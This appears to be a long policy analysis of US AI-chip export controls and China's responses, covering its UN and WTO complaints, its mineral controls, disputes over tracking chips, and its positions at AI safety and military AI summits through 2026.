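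The delay caused confusion about Chinese companies abroad. Quartz (2026) relayed reports that some might have bought Nvidia's advanced Blackwell chips without licences through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. BIS (2026) responded on 31 May with guidance explaining that companies with headquarters or a parent in China still needed licences everywhere, because that requirement was older than the diffusion rule.

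Policy on direct sales to China changed several times. The Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025, then promised in July to license them, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200 and that the United States would receive 25 per cent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). The H200 is more than six times as fast as the H20 at the arithmetic used in AI. In January 2026 BIS began to consider applications case by case. *BIS Export Policy Shift*, a blog post by the technology company Introl, lists conditions that included testing by an outside laboratory and a cap on volume at half the manufacturer's US sales.

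Chinese companies could also use data centres in other countries to rent chips they were not allowed to buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*. On 16 November 2026 BIS issued a rule against this, which took effect three days later. It requires licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Overseas data centres that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies have 90 days to obtain an American licence, according to Russian state outlet Sputnik's *中国商务部回应美收紧AI芯片出口管制* (2026).

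EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 chip scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of them. A data centre in Malaysia may therefore need American permission to serve a Chinese customer, even when the Malaysian and Chinese governments both approve.

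China's Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction" (Xinhua, *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"*, 2026). The second phrase is its usual term for laws that one country applies beyond its borders. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen that week, but the disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

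### China's case at the United Nations

Beijing took its general complaint to the UN General Assembly in 2021, before the broad chip rules existed. The resolution it sponsored, *Promoting international cooperation on peaceful uses in the context of international security* (2021), covers materials, equipment and technology with both civilian and military uses. It accepts that states must prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but objects to "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries for peaceful purposes. It says that arrangements to control such exports should be transparent and open to all states, and that proliferation concerns are best dealt with in universal, non-discriminatory agreements.

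Taken literally, this would end the suppliers' clubs in their present form, since they choose their own members. But the resolution only urged governments to remove restrictions that broke their existing obligations, and asked the Secretary-General to collect those governments' views. China's difficulty in joining the missile regime, where its application had been pending since 2004, explains some of the wording.

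The UN General Assembly adopted the text on 24 December 2021 by 78 votes to 53, with 32 abstentions. Supporters made up about 60 per cent of the states that voted for or against, but only about 40 per cent of the UN's 193 members, 30 of which did not vote. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2021) lists 27 sponsors, including Russia, Pakistan, Cuba and many African states. The vote shows support for the complaint among developing countries, but not the Global South consensus that Chinese statements often imply.

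Opponents thought the text would weaken controls that protect everyone. New Zealand, which voted against a later version, denied that existing restrictions were undue and said it saw no evidence that removing the export-control regimes would help development (New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *United Nations General Assembly*). The two sides were partly arguing about different things, since a regime that stops a government from buying missile parts may be good for that government's neighbours and still admit members unfairly.

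### The complaint to the World Trade Organization

China filed a complaint against the chip rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO) on 12 December 2022. *Export Controls Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade* (Jaffe, 2026) sets out China's argument. China said the United States controlled about 2,800 items, compared with about 1,800 under internationally recognised agreements. It also argued that the United States restricted civilian goods to preserve its technological lead, and used the foreign direct product rule to compel other WTO members to do the same. It cited the 2018 US statute, whose aims include maintaining "leadership in science, technology, engineering and manufacturing".

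World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members to ban exports or to treat one member worse than another. Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade makes an exception for action that a government "considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall into one of several categories, which include action on goods that supply a military establishment and action taken in time of war or another emergency in international relations.

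The United States replied that national security is a political matter that the WTO cannot review. WTO panels have mostly rejected that view. In 2019, in Ukraine's case against Russian limits on transit, a panel ruled that it could check whether an emergency existed, and found that one did. The United States had largely supported Russia's argument against review. China had agreed with Ukraine that the panel could review the matter, but urged it to use "extreme caution". Three days before China filed its chip complaint, panels found that American steel and aluminium tariffs did not meet the emergency test.

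Jaffe thinks China's chip case would be close. The American controls appear to break the ban on export restrictions, and the United States might fail to prove an emergency. It could do better by arguing that the controls keep goods from a military establishment, since Chinese military bodies have acquired Nvidia chips despite them. No panel has settled what that wording covers. Kim (2025), writing about American chip subsidies, reads the panels' decisions as limiting the exception to war or a complete break in relations. If judges applied that reading to the chip controls, the American defence would be much harder.

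China has updated its WTO complaint three times but never asked for a panel, so no one has ruled on it. A victory would have limited value because the United States has blocked appointments to the WTO's appeal body, which lets a losing government appeal and leave the case unresolved. Other countries could also use a ruling against broad security controls to challenge China's own. The complaint still records one of Beijing's better arguments, that a government comes close to what Beijing means by hegemony when it decides for itself whether its security exception applies and also keeps appeals from being heard.

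### "US Hegemony and Its Perils"

In *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), the Foreign Ministry included chips in a much wider case against the United States, accusing it of political, military, economic, technological and cultural hegemony. Xinhua released the paper on 20 February, and China Daily printed it in full the next day. It is a useful catalogue of official grievances, but its evidence varies widely in quality.

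The economic section starts with the dollar and the IMF's 85 per cent majority rule, which does give the United States a veto. But the ministry also blames American control for IMF loan conditions, which the veto does not cover. It cites a count of 55,465 "additional political conditions" attached to IMF programmes between 1985 and 2014. The ministry calls these conditions political, but they were mainly about economic policy, such as budgets, taxes and state companies.

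The section also claims that the United States gets $100 of goods for a banknote that costs 17 cents to print. This profit, called seigniorage, is real, but foreigners hold much more American debt than American cash, and the US government pays them interest on that debt. Zhou Xiaochuan made a better argument in 2009, that countries depend on a currency whose managers have to put their own economy first.

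The paper's figures on sanctions are better supported. It reports that American sanctions against foreign entities rose by 933 per cent between 2000 and 2021, which matches the US Treasury's own review. It leaves out what the targets had done, that American allies supported many of the sanctions, and that some followed UN decisions.

The paper's section on technology uses Japan as a warning. In the 1980s the United States pressed Japan into a semiconductor agreement, which the paper says almost drove Japanese chipmakers out of world competition, with their market share falling from 50 to 10 per cent. American pressure did hurt them, but so did South Korean competitors and the shift towards personal computers, for which Japanese companies were badly placed. Japan also remained so strong in chipmaking machinery that the United States needed its help against China in 2023.

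The paper's account of Huawei is closer to the record. The United States cut off Huawei's chip supply, lobbied other governments to keep the company out of their 5G networks, and pressed the Netherlands and Japan to restrict equipment. According to the paper, more than 1,000 Chinese companies were by then on American sanctions lists. It describes groups such as the "chips alliance" as small blocs that use democracy as a pretext for a technological blockade, and ends the section with American surveillance of allied leaders such as Angela Merkel. That surveillance helps explain why Beijing later took rumours about trackers in chips seriously.

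The paper asks the United States to examine its conduct but proposes no court, treaty or voting rule to restrain it. Chinese scholars have also written about technological hegemony more generally. In an article translated in Tracking People's Daily's *Cai Cuihong on the Nature & Harms of America's Digital Hegemony*, Cai Cuihong of Fudan University defines digital hegemony as a few countries turning their advantages in technology, platforms, data and rules into power over the global order. By that definition, a fair vote in an AI agency would not be enough to end digital hegemony if the agency's members still depended on one country's chips.

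### Security or commercial advantage

American officials justify the controls by pointing to the military uses of AI and supercomputers, which include designing nuclear weapons, guiding missiles and analysing intelligence. They add that China uses advanced computing to repress its people. Matthew Axelrod, who led enforcement at the Commerce Department, described the December 2024 rules as a way to impede China's military modernisation, its weapons of mass destruction and its "ability to repress human rights". China's policy of "military-civil fusion" encourages companies and the armed forces to share technology, which makes it hard to sell to the companies without also supplying the armed forces.

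Evidence supports this rationale, including the purchases by Chinese military bodies. Simple protectionism is also a poor explanation for the controls, because American companies have lost a large market as a result. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge over unsold H20 chips in 2025 and lobbied hard against the restrictions.

American policy has gone beyond keeping chips from the Chinese armed forces. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, said that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible in technologies such as advanced chips, rather than stay only a couple of generations ahead as before. That policy must also slow Chinese civilian industry, as Beijing alleges. Sullivan and his colleagues would reply that a lead in AI is itself a military advantage. If so, "national security" covers most of a modern economy, and no outside body could easily decide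 where it stops. Czechoslovakia raised the same objection to American controls in 1949, telling other trading nations that practically anything could count as "war potential".

The H200 decision further weakens the security case. A 25 per cent payment does not make a chip less useful to an army, although the volume limits and customer checks might. The administration has argued that selling older chips keeps Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and in July 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that he wanted them "addicted" to it. This strategy is coherent, but it is much closer to what *US Hegemony and Its Perils* describes than to non-proliferation.

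The controls began with real military concerns and have since acquired commercial and diplomatic uses, so neither side's account covers everything Washington has done. The strength of the Chinese charge depends on the rule. It is weak against a ban on sales to a weapons laboratory, but much stronger against the diffusion rule's limits on India and Brazil or a licence requirement for a Malaysian data centre.

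### China's own controls

China has built a similar system. Its Export Control Law, which took effect in December 2020, protects "national security and interests", a phrase at least as broad as the American one. The law allows Beijing to hold foreigners responsible for violations abroad and to retaliate against countries that abuse export controls.

China's most powerful controls are on minerals. China refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets, motors and weapons. It also dominates gallium and germanium, which go into chips and optical equipment. In December 2024, a day after the United States tightened its chip rules, Beijing banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. In April 2025 it required export licences for seven rare earths in response to new American tariffs, and some foreign car factories soon had to stop production.

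In October 2025 China announced a rule that closely resembled the US foreign direct product rule. A foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value. China and the United States then suspended several of their newest measures under a trade truce.

| Type of control | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Goods made in other countries | Foreign direct product rule, which BIS widened for Huawei in 2020 and for chips in 2022 | Rule of October 2025 on products containing Chinese rare earths; suspended a month later |
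| Companies that a listed organisation owns | Rule of September 2025 covering those at least 50 per cent owned; paused for a year that November | A similar 50 per cent test in the October 2025 rare earth rule |
| Exports to the rival country | Chip rules of October 2022, with some sales allowed since | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony from December 2024; suspended in November 2025 |

China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026) reported that the suspension of the mineral ban would expire in late November 2026 and that the two sides had until 10 January to extend the truce.

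In its newest proposal, a draft published on 16 October 2026, China's Commerce Ministry would control exports of 23 AI technologies, including some models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would apply to deploying a restricted model overseas, but not to foreigners using one through a website or app. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt. ChinaTalk noted that month that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect. If the controls took effect, a government in Africa or Latin America would need a licence from Beijing to run a restricted Chinese model on its own computers.

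Western critics see a double standard. China told the General Assembly in 2021 that export controls should be open to all states, but it now writes its own lists alone, and in 2025 it tried to regulate goods made in third countries. American chipmakers add that China has long kept foreign products out of its market. SIA (2025), the industry's lobby group in Washington, complained of subsidies, discriminatory standards and government purchasing rules that favour domestic chips.

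Beijing answers that its controls follow international practice, aim at military uses and do not target any country. It promises licences for civilian buyers. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry said that China's list had roughly 900 items and the American one more than 3,000, and it blamed Washington for starting the exchange. The ministry said that the October 2026 draft would leave most AI technology freely exportable and was intended partly to prevent misuse.

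The claim about timing is largely right for the measures since 2023, most of which followed an American restriction. The claim not to target any country is false for the mineral ban, which named the United States. China had also restricted rare earth exports well before the chip dispute. In 2014 the WTO ruled against those quotas, which Beijing had defended as conservation, and China removed them the next year. The case supports both sides, because China had used its control of a scarce input against its trading partners but then obeyed the ruling, while Washington rejected the 2022 ruling on its steel tariffs. But China has not offered any outside body the power to review its new security controls.

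### The H20 and the problem of tracking chips

Many plans for a global AI authority would track chips through sales records or built-in devices. These devices could prove a chip's location, measure its use or disable it if it lacks a valid licence. The United States wants some of the same tools to enforce export controls.

Location checks are the simplest of these devices. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key it holds and returns it, and the server times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres of the server. An operator can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem nearer unless someone has extracted the key. The method shows roughly where a chip is, but not what it is calculating.

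In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require such location checks on advanced chips within 180 days of becoming law. Exporters would have to tell the Commerce Department if they learned a chip had been diverted. Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who backed the House version, had also suggested that chips should not start up without a proper licence.

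China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, about two weeks after Washington had promised to let H20 sales resume. The regulator gave two reasons in its public notice: American lawmakers had called for tracking functions, and American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shut-off technology as mature. It published no technical evidence that the H20 contained either function.

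Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors that would let anyone control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that the chips had no kill switches or spyware and never should, because hackers could exploit such features. He cited the Clipper chip, an American encryption device from the 1990s with built-in government access. Researchers had found serious flaws in it. By mid-August Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the H20, especially for government work.

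The bills that the regulator cited are evidence against its accusation, since Congress would hardly need to require tracking if Nvidia's chips already had it. Chinese officials also had a commercial reason to raise doubts, because they wanted companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers. But Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had secretly placed tracking devices in some shipments of servers to catch smugglers. Although the devices were in the equipment or packaging, not the chips, a Chinese buyer could reasonably wonder what else American agencies might add. In December Nvidia confirmed that it had built optional software that let data centre operators check where their chips were.

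For an AI authority, the episode shows that people will accept a tracking device only if they trust whoever designed it and whoever receives its signals. The same location check could report to an international inspector or to the US Commerce Department, and the buyer might not be able to tell which without access to Nvidia's designs. With Chinese chips, the problem is reversed, because foreign inspectors would have to trust a meter built by Huawei, which the Chinese government can require to cooperate with its intelligence services.

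Tracking chips on paper avoids hidden devices, but much of the information would come from American sources, namely Nvidia's sales records and BIS licences. An agency that relied on them would face the objection that Sha Zukang raised against American intelligence in the test-ban talks, that the owner of the information decides what to reveal. The records are also incomplete. On 3 December 2026 senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China. Under the Berkeley draft treaty, Chinese companies would have to move any large cluster, even one containing smuggled chips, into a monitored facility. Declaring such a cluster would give Washington evidence that their suppliers, and perhaps the companies themselves, had violated export controls.

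## Beijing takes the critique into AI diplomacy, 2023 to early 2025

China brought its complaint about chips into the UN Security Council's first debate on AI, which Britain convened on 18 July 2023. The Chinese ambassador, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony, building "exclusive small clubs" and obstructing the progress of others. He evidently meant the United States, which had imposed its broad chip rules nine months earlier. Zhang also asked for the UN to coordinate AI governance and for developing countries to have more say in decisions (Zhang, 2023, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*). He wanted humans to be able to press a "stop button" at critical moments, but wanted each country to write rules suited to its own conditions.

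The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had opened the debate with a more concrete idea. According to the verbatim record of the UN Security Council's *9381st meeting* (2023), he welcomed calls for a new UN body inspired by the IAEA, the International Civil Aviation Organization and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. The aviation body sets rules for air travel and the climate panel only reviews research, so governments could support the idea with very different bodies in mind. Guterres wanted the new body to run agreed monitoring systems. Zhang thought many of Guterres's proposals deserved study but did not endorse a new body. He spoke of guiding principles and, citing an earlier Chinese paper, of an international mechanism in which every country could take part.

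### The Global AI Governance Initiative

Beijing went further three months later, on 18 October 2023, when Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative at a forum in Beijing for countries in the Belt and Road programme. Washington had tightened its chip controls the day before, though the Chinese text was probably ready by then. China sent the initiative to Guterres the following week with a *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023). The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, makes eleven recommendations, several of which restate complaints China had made about older institutions.

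On sovereignty, the Initiative says AI suppliers should obey the laws of the countries they sell to. It also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in another country's "social systems". China had made a similar demand about internet policy. The clause on local law would protect a government that wants foreign chatbots to follow its censorship rules. It could also cause trouble for Chinese suppliers. Basu warns that a Chinese language model might censor subjects such as the right to protest wherever it runs, which could conflict with local law in some countries.

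The Initiative calls for all countries to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever their size, strength or social system. Beijing made a similar demand in the 1960s, when it accused the nuclear powers of denying equality to latecomers. The mention of social systems may also reflect CoCom's embargo, which restricted exports to communist countries. But China has not always insisted on equal rights. It accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty's privileges for nuclear-weapon states, and it has a permanent seat and a veto in the Security Council.

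The same recommendation opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold back other countries' AI. China had long made the same objection to the suppliers' clubs, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, which never admitted it. The next sentence opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures", which in 2023 plainly referred to American chip controls. By that standard, China's rare earth rule of October 2025 would be hard to defend. The Initiative also calls for developers to make AI available on open-source terms, a policy that Chinese agencies were reconsidering by 2026.

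The Initiative demands more "representation and voice" for developing countries, the usual language of IMF and World Bank reform. At the IMF, China asks for votes weighted by economic size, but the Initiative favours decisions by consensus, with "full respect" for differences between countries' policies. Consensus would let Zambia block a decision as easily as China or the United States could.

The Initiative's only commitment on an institution is in its last sentence, where China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework to establish an international institution to govern AI". This endorses talks but does not commit China to join any institution they produce. The word "govern" suggests something stronger than an AI cooperation body, but the text does not give the institution power to bind its members, inspect data centres or punish violations. It also leaves open the voting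 rules, budget, staff and headquarters, and whether the Security Council would have a role.

The Initiative comes closest to verification where it calls for a system that tests AI according to its level of risk, and for technology that people can review, monitor and trace. This passage mentions developers' duties but does not say who would review the technology, so a Chinese regulator could carry out all of it without admitting foreign inspectors. A Chinese official could therefore later reject an international AI agency modeled on the IAEA without contradicting the Initiative, even though an American reader could find support for such an agency in it.

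### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

Two weeks after Xi's announcement, Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The government's decision to invite China caused a dispute within its own party. Former prime minister Liz Truss urged her successor, Rishi Sunak, to reconsider and stressed the need to work with allies, according to Chatham House's *Balancing China's role in the UK's AI agenda* (2023).

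Wu Zhaohui, China's vice-minister of science and technology, spoke in the opening session. China Daily reported that he presented Xi's Initiative and repeated its line about equal rights. NDTV quoted him as offering to contribute to "an international mechanism with global participation". China then signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. The declaration recognised that the most advanced AI could cause serious harm and called for cooperation, but it created no duties.

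On the second day, however, Britain held what it called a meeting of "like-minded" governments and left Wu out of the guest list, the public handshakes and the group photograph. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, had said it might not be appropriate for China to join some sessions. Wu attended anyway, as his ministry revealed the next day, according to Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*. China did not back that day's agreement on testing AI models, and the ministry declined to explain why. The British hosts had put China in an awkward position by refusing to acknowledge that its minister was in the room. Sunak still considered the invitation a success, because critics had predicted that no agreement with China was possible.

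South Korea and Britain held the next summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. They again invited China only to the ministers' meeting, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Leaders of ten countries and the EU had signed a declaration the day before the ministers met. The ministers agreed to work on guidelines for safety tests and on thresholds at which AI would pose severe risks, such as helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon (UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). The Independent reported that China took part in the talks but did not sign the ministers' agreement. Beijing's reason is not publicly known.

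The AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024) lists India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda among its signatories, so solidarity with developing countries does not explain China's refusal to sign. That membership also makes it hard to call the group a club of rich Western states, though two American allies convened it.

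At the Paris summit of February 2025, which France chaired with India, China signed the final statement and the United States refused. The statement dealt mostly with inclusive and sustainable AI and covered catastrophic risks less than the earlier texts had. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "greater focus and urgency" on several topics. According to CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, Washington gave no official reason for not signing, but Vice-President JD Vance warned in his speech that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain did not sign either, complaining that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough. The statement's broad aims resembled those of China's own Initiative, so Beijing gave up little by signing and sided with the majority.

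### Two resolutions at the General Assembly

At the UN, China and the United States supported each other's texts. The United States drafted the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which calls for "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems that respect human rights and help development. The United Nations' *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* lists 55 original sponsors, and China is not among them. Khaleej Times reported that American officials described "lots of heated conversations" in the negotiations but said they had actively engaged China, Russia and Cuba. China had joined as a co-sponsor by the time the Assembly adopted the text by consensus on 21 March 2024. Chinese analysts in Global Times' *Cooperation among major countries important to AI devt* (2024) presented the decision as an example of true multilateralism, Beijing's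 phrase for decisions taken by all states under the UN Charter.

China introduced its own resolution a few months later, and the Assembly adopted it by consensus on 1 July. It had more than 140 sponsors, including the United States. China's new ambassador, Fu Cong, thanked Washington for its "positive role" (Lederer 2024, *China and U.S. agree on something as Washington supports Beijing-sponsored UN resolution*). He called the American text more general and said his own focused on capacity building, meaning the skills, money and equipment that poorer countries need to use AI.

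To win that support, China settled for weaker language than it had used in the Initiative. The UN General Assembly's *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (2024) does not mention technological monopoly, coercive measures or exclusive groups. It notes with concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder the development of AI. Washington denies that its chip controls break the law, so it could accept this wording. The resolution asks countries to share technology, but only "on mutually agreed terms", and repeatedly affirms human rights. Fu told reporters that China wanted to highlight the UN's central role in governing AI, but the resolution gives the UN a central role only in "international development cooperation". It does not mention a new AI institution, and it excludes military uses.

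The resolution did preserve part of Beijing's complaint by calling for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment" for AI. The phrase was vague enough for Washington to support, and Fu used it against American policy the same day. At the press conference after the vote, he cited it against a US Treasury plan to restrict American investment in Chinese AI, chips and quantum computing, warning that such restrictions would divide the world's AI standards and rules.

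China's 2021 resolution on export controls had divided the Assembly. On AI, China dropped its sharpest demands, and the Assembly adopted its resolution by consensus. The number of sponsors is therefore weak evidence of support for Beijing's wider programme. Zambia, for example, was an original sponsor of the American text and later joined China in leading a UN group on AI capacity building. According to Basu, many developing countries are willing to use Chinese products and attend Chinese seminars without accepting Beijing's view of how states should control technology.

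China reserved its harsher language for speeches. At another Security Council meeting on AI, which the United States chaired in December 2024, Fu said that AI was not a pie for a small group to divide. He opposed "discriminatory barriers based on ideological differences" and rules that a few countries impose on the rest, according to China Daily (2024).

### The military summits

The Netherlands held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain in The Hague in February 2023, with South Korea as co-host. China joined about 60 governments in endorsing a "call to action", which DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use* describes as modest and without legal force. A second summit followed in Seoul in September 2024, with Kenya, the Netherlands, Singapore and Britain as co-hosts. The organisers excluded Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, but invited China.

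This time about 60 of nearly 100 countries present endorsed a more detailed "Blueprint for Action", and China did not. The Blueprint was no more binding than the earlier text, but it asked states to keep humans in control of actions concerning the use of nuclear weapons (GZERO Media, 2024). The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said the first summit had been about shared understanding and governments were now "getting more towards action".

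China's Foreign Ministry avoided the question of why China had refused. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), Mao listed China's principles, such as prudence and multilateralism, and said other delegations had received them well. Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) accused foreign media of "hyping" the refusal but did not explain it either. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) suggests the reasons were probably strategic and notes that India and Israel also declined.

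The nuclear clause may have been the obstacle, although two months later Xi agreed with President Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Blueprint's wording was broader because it also covered actions that inform that decision. A military that wanted to use AI in its early-warning systems could therefore accept Xi's promise more easily than the Blueprint.

### The groups without China

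Some Western-led groups gave China no choice about whether to take part. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023 and tied it to their "shared democratic values". On 30 October, twelve days after Xi announced his Initiative, the G7 published a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. China was excluded because it is not a member, but Beijing could still object that seven governments had written a code they hoped companies everywhere would follow.

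The network of AI safety institutes is a more direct example, because its founders had to choose members. These institutes are government bodies that study and test advanced models. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo launched the network at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and it first met in San Francisco that November. Its members were the United States, Britain, Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the EU.

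Raimondo spoke of coordination with "our allies and like-minded partners", according to the U.S. Commerce Department (2024). She did not rule out Chinese involvement. In ABC News' *Biden administration to host international AI safety meeting in San Francisco*, she said organisers were still deciding which other scientists might come, and that every country should be able to oppose the use of AI in nuclear weapons or bioterrorism. China's lack of a single safety institute might have been a practical reason for leaving it out, but several members, including Kenya, had not set one up either.

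Western governments had a reasonable security concern, because tests of dangerous abilities can reveal how to misuse a model. British lawmakers had already questioned whether a military rival should attend meetings on sensitive technology. But this concern applies much more to test results than to the definitions and methods the network also worked on, which China would need to understand if it were ever to follow the same rules.

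*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a different reason for valuing the group: it offered a chance to extend American leadership in AI governance. CSIS noted that the EU was writing codes of practice for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and might draw on the network's findings. Membership could therefore help the United States influence European rules. If so, Chinese companies that wanted to sell powerful models in Europe might face requirements first developed in a group China did not belong to, much as the Wassenaar Arrangement's lists affect what China can buy. This is one of the better arguments for Beijing's complaint, even though the network could not bind anyone.

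### Equal treatment and specific promises

The table shows the meetings and resolutions where China could take a position.

| Forum | Convener | Who could take part | Did China sign or support the text? | Reason China gave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI summit, The Hague, February 2023 | Netherlands, with South Korea | Governments including China | Yes | None known |
| Security Council debate, July 2023 | Britain | The Council's 15 members | No text to sign | Not applicable |
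| Bletchley, November 2023 | Britain | 28 countries and the EU; a smaller group on day two, with China unannounced | Declaration yes, testing agreement no | Willing to help build a mechanism open to all; declined to explain its refusal on testing |
| First UN resolution, March 2024 | United States | All 193 UN members | Yes, as a co-sponsor | No official reason known; analysts in state media cited true multilateralism |
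| Seoul AI summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | China at the ministers' meeting only | No | None known |
| Second UN resolution, July 2024 | China | All 193 UN members | Yes, as its sponsor | To narrow the gap between rich and poor countries |
| Military AI summit, Seoul, September 2024 | South Korea, with four co-hosts | Nearly 100 countries, without Russia | No | None; the ministry restated general principles |
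| Paris, February 2025 | France, with India | Governments including China and the United States | Yes | None known |

China does not reject bodies simply because Western countries convene them. It endorsed texts from Dutch, British and French summits and co-sponsored an American resolution. It also sent officials to meetings where it then refused to sign the resulting texts.

A more plausible reading is that China joins where others admit it as an equal and nothing binds it. Its treatment at Bletchley and at the Seoul AI summit fits the condition of equal admission. At Bletchley, China signed the declaration issued on the day its minister spoke in public, but not the agreement reached on the day the hosts concealed his presence. In Seoul, the organisers kept China out of the leaders' meeting, and it then declined to sign the ministers' statement. The condition that nothing binds China explains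 little, because the texts it refused were not binding either. The Seoul summit on military AI is also hard to reconcile with this reading, because China had the same standing there as other governments and still refused to sign.

The refused texts were also more specific than those China accepted, which mostly set out principles or offered help with development. One refused text concerned tests of AI models, another the thresholds for severe risk, and the third human control over nuclear weapons. Other governments can measure a country's conduct against a voluntary promise on such matters, and the promise can become the first draft of a binding rule. This pattern suggests that China prefers vague promises, but the inference rests on only three refusals, which Beijing did not explain, and in two of them China also had reason to resent its treatment. The preference is not unique to China,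 either. India also refused the military Blueprint, and the United States would not sign even the general statement in Paris.

China has accepted binding rules elsewhere, most notably in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it helped negotiate that treaty and has the same duties as every other member. No one offered China comparable terms on AI in these two years. The period's only binding international AI treaty came from the Council of Europe, a European human rights organisation, which opened it for signature in September 2024. The United States, Japan and several Latin American countries took part in the negotiations, but China did not, so Beijing never had to say whether it would accept a binding rule on AI.

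## What Chinese scholars say about an international AI agency, 2023–2026

Chinese diplomats signed general declarations on AI and avoided more specific ones, but some of China's best-known scientists signed proposals for red lines, audits and an international body to check compliance. Other Chinese writers see AI rules mainly as a contest for influence, or worry more that poor countries will have no access to the technology. Some hold several of these views at once. Dong Ting, an associate professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, for example, accuses the United States of using safety rules to protect its companies, but concludes that rivals need strict verification.

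### Safety rules and the American lead

In *China's AI Gambit*, Liu Shaoshan, a leading researcher on AI for robots, argues that the worldwide adoption of the American protocols TCP/IP gave Washington "a truly global mechanism of discursive control". He expects AI systems to spread their makers' standards in the same way, and wants China to distribute its open-source models as widely as possible. A country whose models everyone uses would gain institutional discourse power without needing votes in a standards body. Anyone who accepts these premises has a reason to distrust rules that slow the spread of open models, though Liu was not writing about an AI agency.

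The Chinese Zhongjiao Open Source Innovation Research Institute applies similar reasoning to governance. According to a digest of its analysis, *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* (2026), the institute believes Washington wants to entrench its dominance through export controls, exclusive groups such as the G7's Hiroshima process, and the export of American standards. It describes Chinese open-weight models as given without conditions and American ones as a way to lock in users. That contrast has weakened since October 2026, when Beijing proposed export controls on some Chinese models. Despite these criticisms of Washington, the institute lists six areas where the two countries could cooperate, starting with extreme risks such as models that help people make biological weapons.

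Dong (2026), in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, uses Anthropic's Mythos model as an example. Anthropic gave the model to selected institutions in April 2026 and released it to the public only after adding safeguards. Dong objects that American institutions wrote most of the standards for judging whether such a model is dangerous, and that outsiders could hardly tell whether the company had assessed itself. Dong also argues that access depended more on geopolitical camp than on safety record, and that terms such as "responsible scaling" and "frontier threshold" had become tools of industrial policy.

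Dong does not list who received access, and Anthropic had a security reason to begin with organisations it knew. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai treat the danger as real, noting that Mythos reportedly found more than 10,000 serious software flaws in its first month of closed testing. Dong also accepts that the risks are real, but complains that when governments use the same words to describe a danger and to exclude a competitor, it is hard to tell which they intend.

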